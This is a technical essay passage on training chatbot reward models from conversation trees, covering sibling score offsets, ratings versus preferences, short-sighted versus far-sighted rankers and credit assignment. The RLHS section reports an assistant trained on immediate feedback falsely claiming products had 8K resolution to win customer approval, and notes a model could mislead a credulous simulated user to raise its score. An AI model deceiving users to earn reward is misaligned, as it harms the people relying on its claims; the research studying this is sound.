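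Replies to different prompts might be easier to compare when the prompts are similar. Sun and colleagues describe an earlier method, Relative Preference Optimization, that compares replies to identical and similar questions and uses the similarity of the replies to weight the pairs. Conversation trees offer many candidates for such comparisons because their branches often share a goal. In the example tree, a rater could sensibly ask "Which reply does more to fix the program?" about all 15 pairs.

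### Rating replies one at a time

A rating applies to a single reply, so it can help set a group's offset without comparing the group with others. In the example, accurate ratings of A, A1 and B1, combined with the sibling gaps, would determine all six merits. They would also set the scale's zero point, which comparisons never do.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models trained on ratings with reward models trained on preferences. Annotators saw a prompt with two replies, rated each on five-point scales for helpfulness and other qualities, and then said which they preferred and how strongly. The researchers tested the models on RewardBench, where a model must choose the better of two replies to the same prompt.

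| Training data | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Preferences, ordinary Bradley-Terry loss | 91.5% |
| Preferences, loss multiplied by strength of preference | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Ratings first, then preferences multiplied by strength | 93.7% |

Ratings and preferences worked about equally well, and combining them was slightly better. Preferences add detail that a five-point scale misses. In 45.5 per cent of cases where two replies had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them.

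Wang and colleagues explain that a model trained on helpfulness ratings gives scores with a fixed meaning, from 0 for unhelpful to 4 for perfectly helpful. They write that Bradley-Terry scores make sense only alongside the scores of other replies to the same prompt. They recommend models trained on ratings for filtering training data by an absolute threshold. RewardBench can't show this main benefit of ratings because it compares only siblings.

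Training a reward model on ratings first doesn't keep its scores on the rating scale once it trains on preferences. The team's best model learned from ratings and then from preferences, and the researchers then extrapolated the change in its weights a little further. Its scores on RewardBench ran from −33.5 to 2.65. Some of that spread may come from the extrapolation, but nothing in the preference training would have kept the scores within the ratings' range of 0 to 4. To keep the scale, a developer would have to keep using the ratings during preference training, as the search engineers did by adding the two losses.

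#### Differing standards

Ratings have an offset problem of their own, because some raters are stricter than others. Suppose a lenient volunteer rates A1 and A2 one point too high, and a strict one rates B1 and B2 one point too low. A1 and A2 then get 2 and 1, while B1 and B2 get 3 and 2. The gap within each pair is still correct, but the difference between the pairs has shrunk from three points to one, and B2 now ties with A1. Strictness doesn't affect preferences between siblings, because it cancels when the same rater compares them.

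A developer can estimate each rater's strictness and correct for it if the raters' work overlaps. If each rater scores only one branch, no calculation can distinguish a strict rater from a weak branch. Ratings, like comparisons, must therefore be connected, and here the raters provide the connections.

The agreement figures in *HelpSteer2-Preference* don't show how much annotators' standards differ. The paper uses a weighted Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Raw preferences scored 0.489. Keeping the three most similar judgements of each pair and removing pairs with wide disagreement or no clear winner raised κ to 0.878. The helpfulness ratings scored 0.791. Keeping the most similar judgements raises agreement automatically, and agreement about preferences doesn't measure how strict the annotators are.

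#### The unused OpenAssistant ratings

OpenAssistant's ratings of single messages are in one respect better than HelpSteer2's for comparing replies across conversations, because volunteers rated each reply without seeing its siblings. The ratings also cover replies at different turns of the same trees, so researchers could use them to check whether a reward model's offsets track quality within a dialogue. Developers could also add a loss for the quality ratings to the ranking loss.

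The ratings may be noisy, however. According to Wang and colleagues, reward models trained on OpenAssistant's data were at most 60 per cent accurate on RewardBench's harder chat pairs, where guessing gives 50 per cent. Models trained on HelpSteer2 exceeded 80 per cent. Averaging over many ratings and correcting for raters' strictness would reduce the noise, but volunteers may also have interpreted "quality" differently at different points in a conversation.

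#### Coarse labels

Coarse labels may be enough to put replies on one scale. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) adds the labels "good", "normal" and "bad" to preference pairs. Its reward model gives a probability to each rating from 1 to 9, and its loss uses the probability that a rating drawn for the preferred reply is higher than one drawn for the other. Trained on pairs alone, the model tends to push winners towards 9 and losers towards 1, so in the example tree A1 would score far above B2. With labels, training steers good replies towards 7 to 9, normal ones towards 4 to 6, and bad ones towards 1 to 3. If annotators labelled B2 good and A1 normal, B2 would score higher than A1 despite losing to B1.

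To test the scores, experts selected 100 clearly good and 100 clearly bad replies. The model trained without labels scored most good replies above 5 and most bad ones below it. Adding labels moved the scores towards the ends of the scale. This is an easy test because it leaves out the middling replies, where offsets matter most.

The labels had mixed effects on sibling comparisons. For the 32-billion-parameter model, performance on a benchmark of verifiably correct answers rose from 66.1 to 67.3 per cent, but accuracy on RewardBench fell from 91.3 to 88.9. The researchers suspect errors in the labels, which an AI system assigned to the general data with only light manual correction. In a role-playing test with detailed human labels, performance improved on every measure. It improved further when the researchers added unlabelled general preference pairs, so a developer may not need to label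 the whole dataset.

### Learning from users' reactions

Users also judge replies during a conversation, by thanking the assistant or pointing out a mistake. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) turned these reactions into labels for a reward model. They had a language model classify each user's next message in WildChat, a large public collection of conversations between people and chatbots.

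| Reaction to the reply | Label |
|---|---|
| Explicit rejection | 1 |
| Correction of an error | 2 |
| Neutral or unclear | Left out |
| Positive engagement | 3 |
| Explicit satisfaction | 4 |

Clear reactions are rare. In a preliminary sample of 10,000 messages, 82 per cent were neutral, 17 per cent negative and 1 per cent positive. To get more positive examples, the researchers relabelled neutral messages as positive if they closely resembled a nearby message with positive feedback. The final dataset has about 186,000 labelled replies.

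The model learns to answer three yes-or-no questions about each reply: is its label above 1, above 2, and above 3? The loss adds up the errors on these questions, and the score is

1 + P(label above 1) + P(label above 2) + P(label above 3)

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 2.7. This kind of ordinal loss uses the order of the labels but doesn't require the steps between them to be equal. It is also computed for each reply separately, so shifting all the scores in a sibling group by the same amount changes the loss.

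Peng and colleagues tested this with 948 replies from separate WildChat conversations, which users had received either well or badly. They measured how often a well-received reply outscored a badly received one, even if the two came from different conversations. WildReward did significantly better than reward models trained on pairs. The example tree shows why this test is hard. Suppose users receive B1 and B2 well and A, A1 and A2 badly. The true merits order all six pairs of good and bad replies correctly, but the fitted scores, which are perfect among siblings, get 2.5 out of 6, counting each tie as half.

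The comparison favoured WildReward, however, because the test data was labelled by mostly the same process as its training data. Two of the researchers checked the test data, but only to remove negative reactions that seemed to reflect personal taste. A model could also do well partly by recognising frustrated users or difficult requests from the conversation history, without judging the reply. In the Poolwise test, WildReward's offsets seemed no more useful than those of models trained on pairs.

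Reactions also reflect what users want, which can differ from what makes a good reply. Many users complain when an assistant correctly refuses a harmful request. The researchers found 572 such complaints and corrected their labels. Without this small correction, the smaller model's accuracy on pairs where refusing was the right choice fell from 90 to 29 per cent. Users also differ in how readily they complain, as raters differ in strictness. With the same amount of data, models performed better when the reactions came from ten times as many users, perhaps because each user's habits then had less influence.

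In the example tree, user reactions would provide some of the missing links. The user's report that the fix failed would give A a label of 2, and the user's thanks for solving the problem would give B1 a 4. But in B, the assistant asks for the error message, and the user just pastes it. A classifier would probably rate that message neutral, so B would get no label even though it made the solution possible.

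### Adjusting scores without new judgements

A developer can also settle the offsets without collecting any more data. Eisenstein and colleagues, in *Helping or Herding?*, do so with a small penalty on the sum of the two scores in each pair:

loss = −log σ(score of preferred reply − score of other reply) + η · (sum of the two scores)²

The number η sets the strength of the penalty, which is smallest when a pair's scores add up to zero. Each pair's scores in the example tree therefore become +0.5 and −0.5. B1 and A1 get the same score, although B1 is better by three points, and B2 scores one point less than A1.

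The penalty prevents the scores from drifting and gives a unique answer, but it does so by assuming that every pair is equally good on average. In a reward model with shared weights, a small penalty may not centre every pair completely. The closer it comes to doing so, the more it removes any useful differences between prompts that the model has learned.

Sun and colleagues propose a different loss, which has a similar effect when all the pairs are siblings. They train a classifier to predict, from each reply alone, whether it won its comparison, and use the log-odds as the reply's score. In best-of-500 tests, this often worked better than Bradley-Terry training, except when fewer than about 10 per cent of the labels were wrong. Their proof relates a reply's log-odds to its reward minus a constant that depends on its opponents. The constant is the same for all replies if their opponents come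 from one pool, but siblings face only each other, so it can differ between conversations. In the example tree, every winner wins 73 per cent of the time, so A1 and B1 would both score 1 and all the losers would score −1.

#### Subtracting a reference score

In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (2024), Shen, Zhang and colleagues adjust the scores after training the reward model. The starting language model writes several replies to each prompt, and the reward model scores them. During reinforcement learning, the researchers subtract the average of these scores from the score of each new reply to that prompt. This cancels the prompt's offset and leaves the improvement over the starting model.

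GPT-4 compared the resulting assistants with ones trained by ordinary PPO, and people decided the cases in which GPT-4 was inconsistent or called a tie. On Anthropic's harmlessness prompts, the judges preferred the new method's reply 32 per cent of the time and PPO's 15 per cent, and the rest were ties. On another safety dataset, they preferred the new method's reply 37 per cent of the time and PPO's 31 per cent.

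Subtracting a number that depends only on the prompt doesn't change the average policy update, so better offsets can't be the direct cause of this improvement. Lower noise is one likely reason. The researchers' version of PPO also divides rewards by their running standard deviation. Removing the differences between prompts shrinks this divisor, which may have made the gaps between replies count more relative to the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

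The subtraction doesn't put prompts on a common scale of quality, even with a perfect reward model. If the starting model writes either sibling with equal probability, the average merit of its replies is 0.5 after the failed fix and 3.5 after the pasted error message. A1 and B1 are each half a point above the average for their prompt, so they again get the same score.

#### Converting scores to percentiles

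*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) replaces each reply's score with the share of the starting model's replies to the same prompt that score lower, counting ties as half. The new score is always between 0 and 1 and never reverses the order of two siblings. Changing the original scores without changing their order doesn't affect the result, so the method removes both a prompt's offset and the size of the gaps between its scores.

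The researchers estimated each share from 100 replies per prompt. Their error bound gives a 95 per cent probability that such an estimate is within 0.14 of the true share for all possible replies to a prompt. A larger language model judged the trained assistants. Among assistants that had moved equally far from the starting model, those trained with percentile rewards won more comparisons than those trained with other methods on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, and performed about as well on summaries. As with contrastive rewards, the judge compared replies to the same prompt.

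Balashankar and colleagues call this step calibration, meaning that a score should match a reply's rank among replies to the same prompt. Someone filtering data across conversations would instead call scores calibrated if a given score meant the same level of quality in every conversation. The two goals conflict whenever one prompt attracts better replies than another.

The table shows the true merits in the example tree after these adjustments, again assuming the starting model is equally likely to write either sibling. The last column instead subtracts a fixed reference merit of 2 from every reply's merit.

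| Reply | True merit | Centred, or minus the starting model's average | Percentile | Minus a fixed reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −1 |
| B | 0 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −2 |
| A1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −1 |
| A2 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −2 |
| B1 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2 |
| B2 | 3 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |

Centring and percentiles treat all three groups as equally good. They suit single-turn training, where differences between prompts only add noise. But they remove the differences that a developer needs to compare branches. In the Poolwise tests, subtracting prompt averages made the selected replies worse. A fixed reference preserves those differences only because it has the same merit in every group.

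### Adding a shared reference point

Survey researchers can create a fixed reference with anchored best-worst scaling. In ordinary best-worst scaling, people see short lists of items, such as features of a phone, and pick the most and least important on each list. Their choices show how the items compare, but a person who cares about every feature can give the same answers as one who cares about none. The anchored version adds a question about a threshold, such as whether all, some or none of the items on the list are important. The threshold then serves as an extra item on every list.

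Rankers of sibling replies could answer a similar question, such as whether each reply is good enough to send. Suppose the threshold for "good enough" is a merit of 2 and the answers follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Then 73 per cent of rankers would accept B2 and 27 per cent would accept A1. The log-odds are +1 and −1, so B2 is two points better than A1, which is correct. The threshold works like the imaginary document that search engineers add to every query, but with rankers' answers instead of relevance labels.

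Two of the datasets already include a question of this kind. OpenAssistant's volunteers could mark all the replies in a group as factually incorrect, and HelpSteer2's annotators could say that neither reply was valid. Both options identify groups that fall below a threshold. Wang and colleagues excluded the "neither" answers from their preference data, but a developer who kept such answers would have direct evidence that some groups deserve lower scores than others. These answers identify only the worst groups, so a question that splits replies more evenly would provide more information.

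The threshold must mean the same thing in every conversation. After two failed fixes, a ranker might accept a reply that would have seemed poor at the start, and thresholds will differ between rankers just as standards differ between raters. The threshold also may not be the right zero for adding up scores over turns, because a reply can be good enough to send and still not justify another turn. For that purpose, it might be better to ask whether the reply helped the user more than ending the conversation would have.

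## Whether rankers judge the reply itself or where it leads

In the example tree, the guess (A) is better on its own than the request for the error message (B), but a ranker who thinks about the rest of the conversation might well put B first. The dataset records the order of the two replies, but not whether the ranker judged the replies themselves or where they would lead.

A short-sighted ranker judges a reply only on its own merit, while a far-sighted ranker also counts the merits of the replies likely to follow. If the assistant continues as well as it can, A leads to A1, for a total merit of 2, and B leads to B1, for a total of 4.

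| Judgement | A | B | Gap | Rankers who prefer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 1 | 0 | A leads by 1 | 27% |
| Far-sighted | 2 | 4 | B leads by 2 | 88% |

The two kinds of judgement give different gaps only for the first pair. At the last turn the gaps are the same, because no further replies follow.

A pool may include some rankers who judge the reply itself and others who judge where it leads. If the pool is evenly split, 57 per cent prefer B, and the reward model learns a gap of 0.3 in B's favour, which matches neither group's judgement. Most rankers prefer B once more than about 38 per cent of the pool judges where the reply leads, so the preferred reply can depend on who ranked the pair.

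### Far-sighted gaps are differences in advantage

If the assistant always continues as well as it can, the opening prompt has a value, or expected return, of 4, the history after the failed fix has a value of 1, and the history after the pasted error message has a value of 4. The advantage of a reply is then

advantage = merit of the reply + value of the next history − value of the current history

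This gives A an advantage of 1 + 1 − 4 = −2 and B an advantage of 0 + 4 − 4 = 0. The best reply to any history has an advantage of 0, and every other reply has a negative advantage, whose size is how much the user loses by getting that reply instead of the best one.

Siblings share the current history, so its value cancels when we subtract one advantage from the other. B's advantage is therefore 2 higher than A's, the same gap that far-sighted rankers reveal. A reward model trained on far-sighted rankings learns differences in advantage, just as one trained on short-sighted rankings learns differences in merit.

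With these scores, an assistant can choose the top sibling at every turn. In the example, it picks B and then B1, which gives the best conversation in the tree. It never needs to know how B2 compares with A1, and adding the same amount to every score in a sibling group doesn't change its choices. The rankers already made the necessary comparison across branches when they preferred B to A, because they had to weigh a conversation that ends in B1 against one that ends in A1.

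Advantages also add up correctly. Over a two-turn conversation, the value of the middle history enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

(merit₁ + value₂ − value₁) + (merit₂ + 0 − value₂) = merit₁ + merit₂ − value₁

The advantages sum to the return minus the value of the opening prompt, and that value is the same for every conversation in the tree.

| Conversation | Return | Return minus 4 | Sum of advantages |
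|---|---|---|---|
| A, A1 | 2 | −2 | −2 + 0 = −2 |
| A, A2 | 1 | −3 | −2 − 1 = −3 |
| B, B1 | 4 | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| B, B2 | 3 | −1 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

This is the potential-based change used in reward shaping, where each history's potential is its value. It puts B 2 points above A, a result that far-sighted rankings support but short-sighted rankings rule out.

Users' behaviour adds an element of luck. Suppose that only half of users paste the error message when asked, and the others paste something useless, after which the best available reply has a merit of 1. Asking is then worth 2.5 on average, still more than the 2 from guessing. A conversation with one of the unhelpful users returns only 1, which is 1.5 below the value of the opening prompt, although the assistant chose the best reply each time and its advantages add up to 0. In general,

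sum of advantages = return − value of the opening prompt − luck

where luck is the value of the history that the user's message produced, minus the average value over the messages the user might have sent, added up over all the user's messages. Here it is 1 − 2.5 = −1.5.

### What adding up far-sighted scores requires

Far-sighted rankings, like short-sighted ones, don't determine each sibling group's offset. The offsets don't affect which reply an assistant picks as the top sibling, but they do change the totals when a developer adds up scores over a conversation. The developer can fix the offsets by giving the best reply in each group a score of zero, which reproduces the sums in the table. This rule works only for far-sighted rankings. With short-sighted ones, A would score 0 and B −1, and the path that solves the problem would again score lower than the two guesses.

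Centring each group on its average instead can go wrong. Suppose A2 were a disastrous reply with a merit of −9. Centring would then give A1 a score of 5, and the two guesses would total 4, against 1.5 for the path that solves the problem. The failed fix would look like a good position merely because it can be answered very badly. The zero point has to match the continuation that the rankers had in mind, so centring is correct if they assumed that the assistant would pick between siblings at random, since the average reply then has an advantage of zero.

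The best reply must also be in the group. If volunteers had answered the pasted error message only with B2 and something worse, B2 would score 0 even though it is one point below the best reply. If nobody had asked for the error message, a guess would score 0 at the first turn, and the rankings would not show that a better path existed. A policy that later found a better reply than any in the group would score above 0, so it could collect bonuses in that part of the conversation.

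Finally, the ranker's assumption about how the dialogue will continue must stay correct as the policy changes. Suppose the model cannot yet interpret error messages, and its best reply to the pasted one has a merit of 1. Asking (B) leads to a total of 1 and guessing (A) to 2, so a well-informed far-sighted ranker prefers A. If training later teaches the model to read error messages, B becomes the better reply by 2 points, but the stored ranking still favours A. Choosing the sibling with the highest advantage under a given policy produces a policy at least as good as that one, but not necessarily the best possible.

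A common absolute scale would fix short-sighted scores but makes the problem worse for far-sighted ones. Suppose a user includes the error message in the opening prompt. An immediate solution has a merit of 4. A needless question has a merit of 0 and delays the solution, which is then worth only 3. A far-sighted rater would give 4 to the immediate solution, 3 to the question and 3 to the solution that follows it. The delayed conversation then totals 6 and the immediate one 4, because the later solution counts twice. The advantages are 0 for the immediate solution and −1 for the question, so summing advantages ranks the two conversations correctly.

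| Judgement | Choosing the top sibling at each turn | Adding up scores over a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | Can choose badly | Correct if all scores share one scale and a suitable zero |
| Far-sighted | Correct if the assumed continuation is | Correct if the best possible reply to each history also scores zero |

### Preferences as regret

Researchers in robotics and game playing have studied the same ambiguity with short stretches of behaviour, called segments. The usual assumption is that people compare two segments by partial return, the rewards collected within each. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people go by regret instead, meaning how far a segment falls short of the best possible decisions. Regret is the sum of the advantages with the sign reversed. If chance plays no part, it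 equals

regret = value at the start − (rewards during the segment + value at the end)

The probability of preferring one segment to another follows the usual logistic curve, but it depends on the difference in regret instead of the difference in reward. When a segment is a single reply, a ranker who uses partial return judges short-sightedly, while one who uses regret judges far-sightedly.

One of their illustrations compares a segment in which a car speeds towards a brick wall with one in which a car escapes an imminent crash with only a scrape. Nothing bad has happened yet in the first segment, so it has the higher partial return, but most people would prefer the second.

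Knox and colleagues prove that an unlimited number of preferences based on regret is enough to determine which policies are best. Preferences based on partial return can fail to do so when people make no errors, when episodes vary in length, or when each segment contains a single step. In the single-step case, the preferences carry no information about how much later rewards should count. Two of these problems apply directly to chatbot training, because it usually compares single replies and conversations vary in length.

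The proof assumes that people compare every possible pair of segments, including pairs whose segments start at different points. For single replies, sibling comparisons are enough to reach the same conclusion, as long as each group contains every possible reply. The reply with the least regret in each group is optimal, so a policy that always chooses such replies is optimal too, although the rewards may remain uncertain.

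To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a delivery game. A van moves around a grid and loses a dollar or two per move, gains 50 dollars at its destination and loses 50 if it hits a sheep. After playing, the participants compared pairs of short routes. The final dataset has 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

The regret model predicted people's choices better, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for random guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57, 54 and 50 per cent for the choice the person made, so neither model predicted individual choices well. But for a given difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the route that improved the van's position more. With small training sets, reward functions learned under the regret model also led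 to near-optimal driving more often.

The participants knew the rewards and had driven the van themselves. They could see whether it was getting closer to its destination, and the game had no other person whose response they had to predict. A volunteer ranking chatbot replies has none of these advantages. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the regret model assumes people can recognise the best behaviour, an assumption that is less likely to hold when they lack expertise.

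### Treating an advantage as a reward

Suppose that rankers are far-sighted, so the learned scores estimate advantages, but a developer treats them as rewards. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that this mistake does no harm if the advantages are exact. The best reply to every history then scores zero and nothing scores higher, so no conversation can total more than zero. An assistant reaches that maximum by always choosing a reply that scores zero, as it would if it treated the scores as advantages. Discounting later rewards doesn't change this choice.

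Learned scores contain errors, however, so the best score in a group may be slightly above or below zero. The researchers explain the effect using loops, which are sequences of actions that return to where they started. If any loop has a positive total, a policy that adds up the scores can repeat it forever and never finish the task. If all loops have negative totals, the policy will finish even when it shouldn't.

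The researchers tested this in 90 small grid worlds, using artificial preferences based on regret. One method chose the action with the highest learned score at each step. The other treated the scores as rewards and looked for the highest total. The two methods performed the same in 1,005 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of the other 75, they correctly predicted which method would do better from the total scores around loops and whether the best policy ended the task.

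Repeated requests for one more detail can act as a loop if each scores slightly above zero, even though a conversation never returns to exactly the same history. The same can happen when every score includes a positive constant.

The researchers also shifted the scores so that the best action in every situation scored zero, and the difference between the two methods disappeared. But they advise against using this correction in practice, because it can change which policy is best if people actually judged by partial return. The same problem occurs in the example tree, where setting the best short-sighted score in each group to zero makes the two guesses win.

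They suggest instead including the finished state in the comparisons, with a reward of zero for every step spent there. This moved the best scores closer to zero, though not all the way. For a chatbot, this would mean letting rankers compare replies with ending the conversation.

Knox and colleagues use this argument to reinterpret how developers train chatbots. Standard training treats each turn as a complete episode and maximises its score separately. This is exactly right if the scores are advantages, because an advantage already accounts for the rest of the conversation. The reinterpretation changes what the score means but leaves the training code the same. It would explain why single-turn training works as well as it does, but only if rankers are far-sighted. The evidence that they are comes from the delivery game, where looking ahead is much easier than in a chatbot conversation.

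### What rankers see and what they are asked

OpenAssistant's rankers don't see how the conversation continues after each reply, and they are told to consider which reply best satisfies the user's request. This instruction encourages them to judge a reply by its immediate result rather than by where it leads. For example, if a user asks how to stop a program from crashing, a reply that asks for the error message doesn't satisfy the request, even though it might lead to a fix.

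But the guidelines that Kilcher and colleagues reproduce also tell rankers to order replies by how well they follow the guidelines. The rules for writing replies tell volunteers to avoid unfounded assumptions, not to dodge a question, and not to answer an unclear request if the answer could conflict with another reading of it. A ranker applying these rules would mark down A, the guess, for its assumption, or B if they saw it as dodging the question. OpenAssistant's volunteers could therefore have followed the instructions while using either kind of judgement.

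Even rankers who try to judge where a reply leads may not be able to. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) argues that a person often can't tell whether a clarifying question is better than a direct answer without seeing how the user responds and what the assistant does with that response. A chatbot should usually answer directly, but asking may be better when it lacks the necessary information. The paper concludes that ranking single turns can introduce harmful biases, and its method trains on comparisons of whole conversations instead.

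An experienced programmer could probably predict that the error message will help. The ranker also needs to predict how well this model will use it, which is harder, especially if the model is still being trained. In a conversation tree, both A and B have continuations, which may already provide part of the answer. A project could rank A and B after the next turn and show rankers both branches. Each branch would still be only one example of how the conversation might go, so a lucky or unlucky follow-up could decide the ranking.

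### Simulating the next turn

*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) proposes a procedure that would show annotators those later turns. Each annotator would answer the model's clarifying question, see its next reply, and then judge whether the conversation gave them what they wanted. In the experiment, language models simulated the users, and no human annotators took part.

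The researchers used short factual queries that people had typed into Google and that often have more than one reasonable answer. Existing datasets list the answers that different people found, and each simulated user was looking for a different one of these answers. A model wrote six clarifying questions for each query. The simulated users responded to each question, and another model then gave each user a final answer. The best clarifying question was the one that led to the expected answer for the most users.

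The team used these preferences to train three language models with DPO. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same candidates, but with preferences from an existing reward model trained on 3.8 million single-turn comparisons. They tested the resulting models on 1,960 questions, of which 1,172 were ambiguous. The table gives F1 scores, which rise when a model covers more of the expected answers and fall when it gives wrong ones.

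| Behaviour and source of preferences | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly, no preference training | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Asks first, no preference training | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Asks first, single-turn reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Asks first, likelihood of expected answers after the next turn | 27.2 | 35.9 | 31.5 |
| Asks first, correct answers after the next turn | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

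Preferences based on correct later answers beat those from the single-turn reward model by 4.4 to 5.6 points. But the two methods differ in more than whether they consider later turns, because the first used the known correct answers while the reward model was a general judge of chatbot replies. The method in the fourth row also considers what follows the reply, by measuring how probable the expected answers become after the user's response, and for Llama 2 it did slightly worse than the reward model.

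The simulated users also knew the answer they were looking for. The researchers discarded any response that contained it outright, but subtler hints could have remained. Such hints might help explain why asking first improved scores even on questions with only one listed answer.

Those results come from comparing clarifying questions with each other. To teach a model when to ask, Zhang and colleagues added a direct answer to the candidates and preferred it in ties. With this training, the Llama 2 model asked a question 56 per cent of the time instead of 12 per cent, and its F1 score rose from 21.3 to 24.3. When it asked equally often but on randomly chosen queries, the score was 23.4, so choosing when to ask accounted for 0.9 points of the gain.

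The experiment also shows that a clarifying question is worth less when the model that continues the dialogue makes poorer use of the answer. In the main tests, a separate model wrote all the final answers. When the researchers merged it with the model that asked the questions, F1 scores fell by between 1.9 and 4.1 points.

### Judging after the outcome

The reply itself can mislead a far-sighted ranker who has to guess the outcome. If A confidently promises that its fix will work, a ranker may expect the conversation to end well and score A highly. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that training on such forecasts rewards a model for making people optimistic, whether or not things turn out well.

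They tested this with a shopping assistant that could see the features of three products while the user could not. A larger language model played the customer. One version of the assistant learned from preferences the customer gave immediately after the conversation, and another learned from preferences given after the customer found out whether the purchase met its requirements. In one example, the version trained on immediate feedback falsely claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, while the other correctly replied that none did.

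The researchers then recruited 200 people to try the two assistants. Each participant received a shopping requirement, talked to one assistant, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
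| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The regret rate here is based on whether buyers chose to return the product. Before they knew the outcome, people rated the two assistants about equally, so a comparison at that point would have shown almost no difference between a model that helped users and one that misled them.

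Liang and colleagues simulate the outcome with a model that doesn't see the assistant's claims, so the assistant can't improve its score by influencing any mistakes in the simulation. A simulated user who believes everything the assistant says would be a poor judge of where a reply leads, because the assistant could improve its score by misleading that user.

The outcome in this study comes after the last message, so the short-sighted and far-sighted gaps can differ even for the final replies in a conversation. In the example tree, the gap of 1 between B1 and B2 would change if B2's fix damaged the user's files a week later.

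### Changing the question

Developers can also try to influence which kind of judgement people make. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, returned to the delivery game and varied the question participants answered about two routes. A control group chose the route they preferred. Another group chose the route with "better immediate outcomes", and a third chose the one that "reflects better decision-making".

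With nine people in each group, asking about immediate outcomes produced a small but statistically significant shift in choices towards partial return. Asking about decision-making shifted choices slightly towards regret, but not significantly.

Teaching people how to calculate partial return or regret had a clearer effect. With ten people in each group, both kinds of training made choices fit the intended model significantly better. When participants trained on the delivery game and then judged routes in a different game, only partial-return training still had a significant effect. The researchers suspect that calculating regret tired participants. The untrained group's choices also already fit the regret model well, better than the choices of people trained in partial return fit the partial-return model.

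Training people to judge more consistently by partial return, a short-sighted measure, did not always help the learning algorithm. In the original game, people trained this way followed partial return closely, but the reward functions learned from their choices performed comparatively poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the information that partial-return preferences leave out.

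For chatbot replies, the two questions might be "Which reply is more useful as it stands?" and "Which reply is the better next step?" If a project recorded which question each ranker answered, the developer would know whether to treat the gaps as differences in merit or in advantage. The project could also ask both questions about the same siblings. Pairs such as A and B, where the answers differ, would show where judging one reply at a time leads the assistant away from the better conversation. But the wording alone may have little effect, and it can't give a ranker information about how the user will respond.

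## Assigning credit to earlier turns

When a conversation ends well, several replies may deserve the credit. In the example tree, B1 solves the problem, but only because B asked for the error message one turn earlier. In reinforcement learning, credit assignment means working out how much each earlier action contributed to a later result. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment in language models. Typically, the model takes many steps and gets feedback only at the end on whether it succeeded.

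### Comparing what follows each sibling

Credit assignment is easier at a branching point because sibling replies share their whole history. If conversations end better after reply B than after its sibling, reply A, the difference comes either from the replies or from chance, such as which user happened to answer. With two unrelated conversations, a difference in topic, user or anything said earlier could explain why one ended better.

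To estimate the difference, a developer continues the conversation from each sibling, scores every ending, and averages the results below each sibling:

credit of B over A = average result after B − average result after A

In the example tree, the two conversations that continue from A have returns of 2 and 1, an average of 1.5. The two that continue from B have returns of 4 and 3, an average of 3.5, so B is better by 2 points. This estimate depends on which model writes the continuations, since B is worth less if that model can't read error messages.

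Zhang proves that such an estimate is correct on average if both replies start from the same restored state and the same rules govern what follows. But the text of the conversation may not capture the whole state. In one of Zhang's examples, a hidden factor determines which action the model takes, and the recorded text, actions and results are equally consistent with the action having helped or harmed.

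In a chat, much of the hidden state is in the user's mind. A developer can restart a simulated user from the same point, but a person who has read reply A can't forget it before reading reply B. OpenAssistant avoids this problem because different volunteers can write the follow-ups to A and B. Differences between the volunteers can then be treated as random variation, as long as the replies didn't influence who joined which branch.

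#### Noise from a single follow-up

OpenAssistant's usual settings allow one user follow-up per assistant reply, so chance has a large effect on which reply looks better. Suppose again that only half of users paste the error message when asked. The others paste something useless, after which the two available replies have merits of 1 and 0. The average result after B is 3.5 with a helpful user and 0.5 with an unhelpful one, or 2 overall. If the result after A still averages 1.5, B is better by 0.5. But a tree with one follow-up per reply shows B ahead by 2 half the time and A ahead by 1 the other half.

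More replies to the same follow-up barely help. If *M* users respond to B and the policy writes *k* replies to each of them, the variance of the average result is

(variance between users + variance between replies / k) / M

Here the variance between users is 2.25 and the variance between replies is 0.25. One follow-up with one reply gives a total variance of 2.5. A second reply to the same follow-up lowers the total only to 2.375, and more replies can't bring it below 2.25. Adding a second follow-up instead, with one reply to each, halves the total from 2.5 to 1.25. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.25, half the true difference between A and B, takes 40 follow-ups with one reply each.

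A model trained on many similar trees can average out some of this noise, but only if the training data include the size of each difference. If a developer records only which sibling led to the better result, A and B look equally good because each wins half the time, even though B wins by 2 points and loses by 1.

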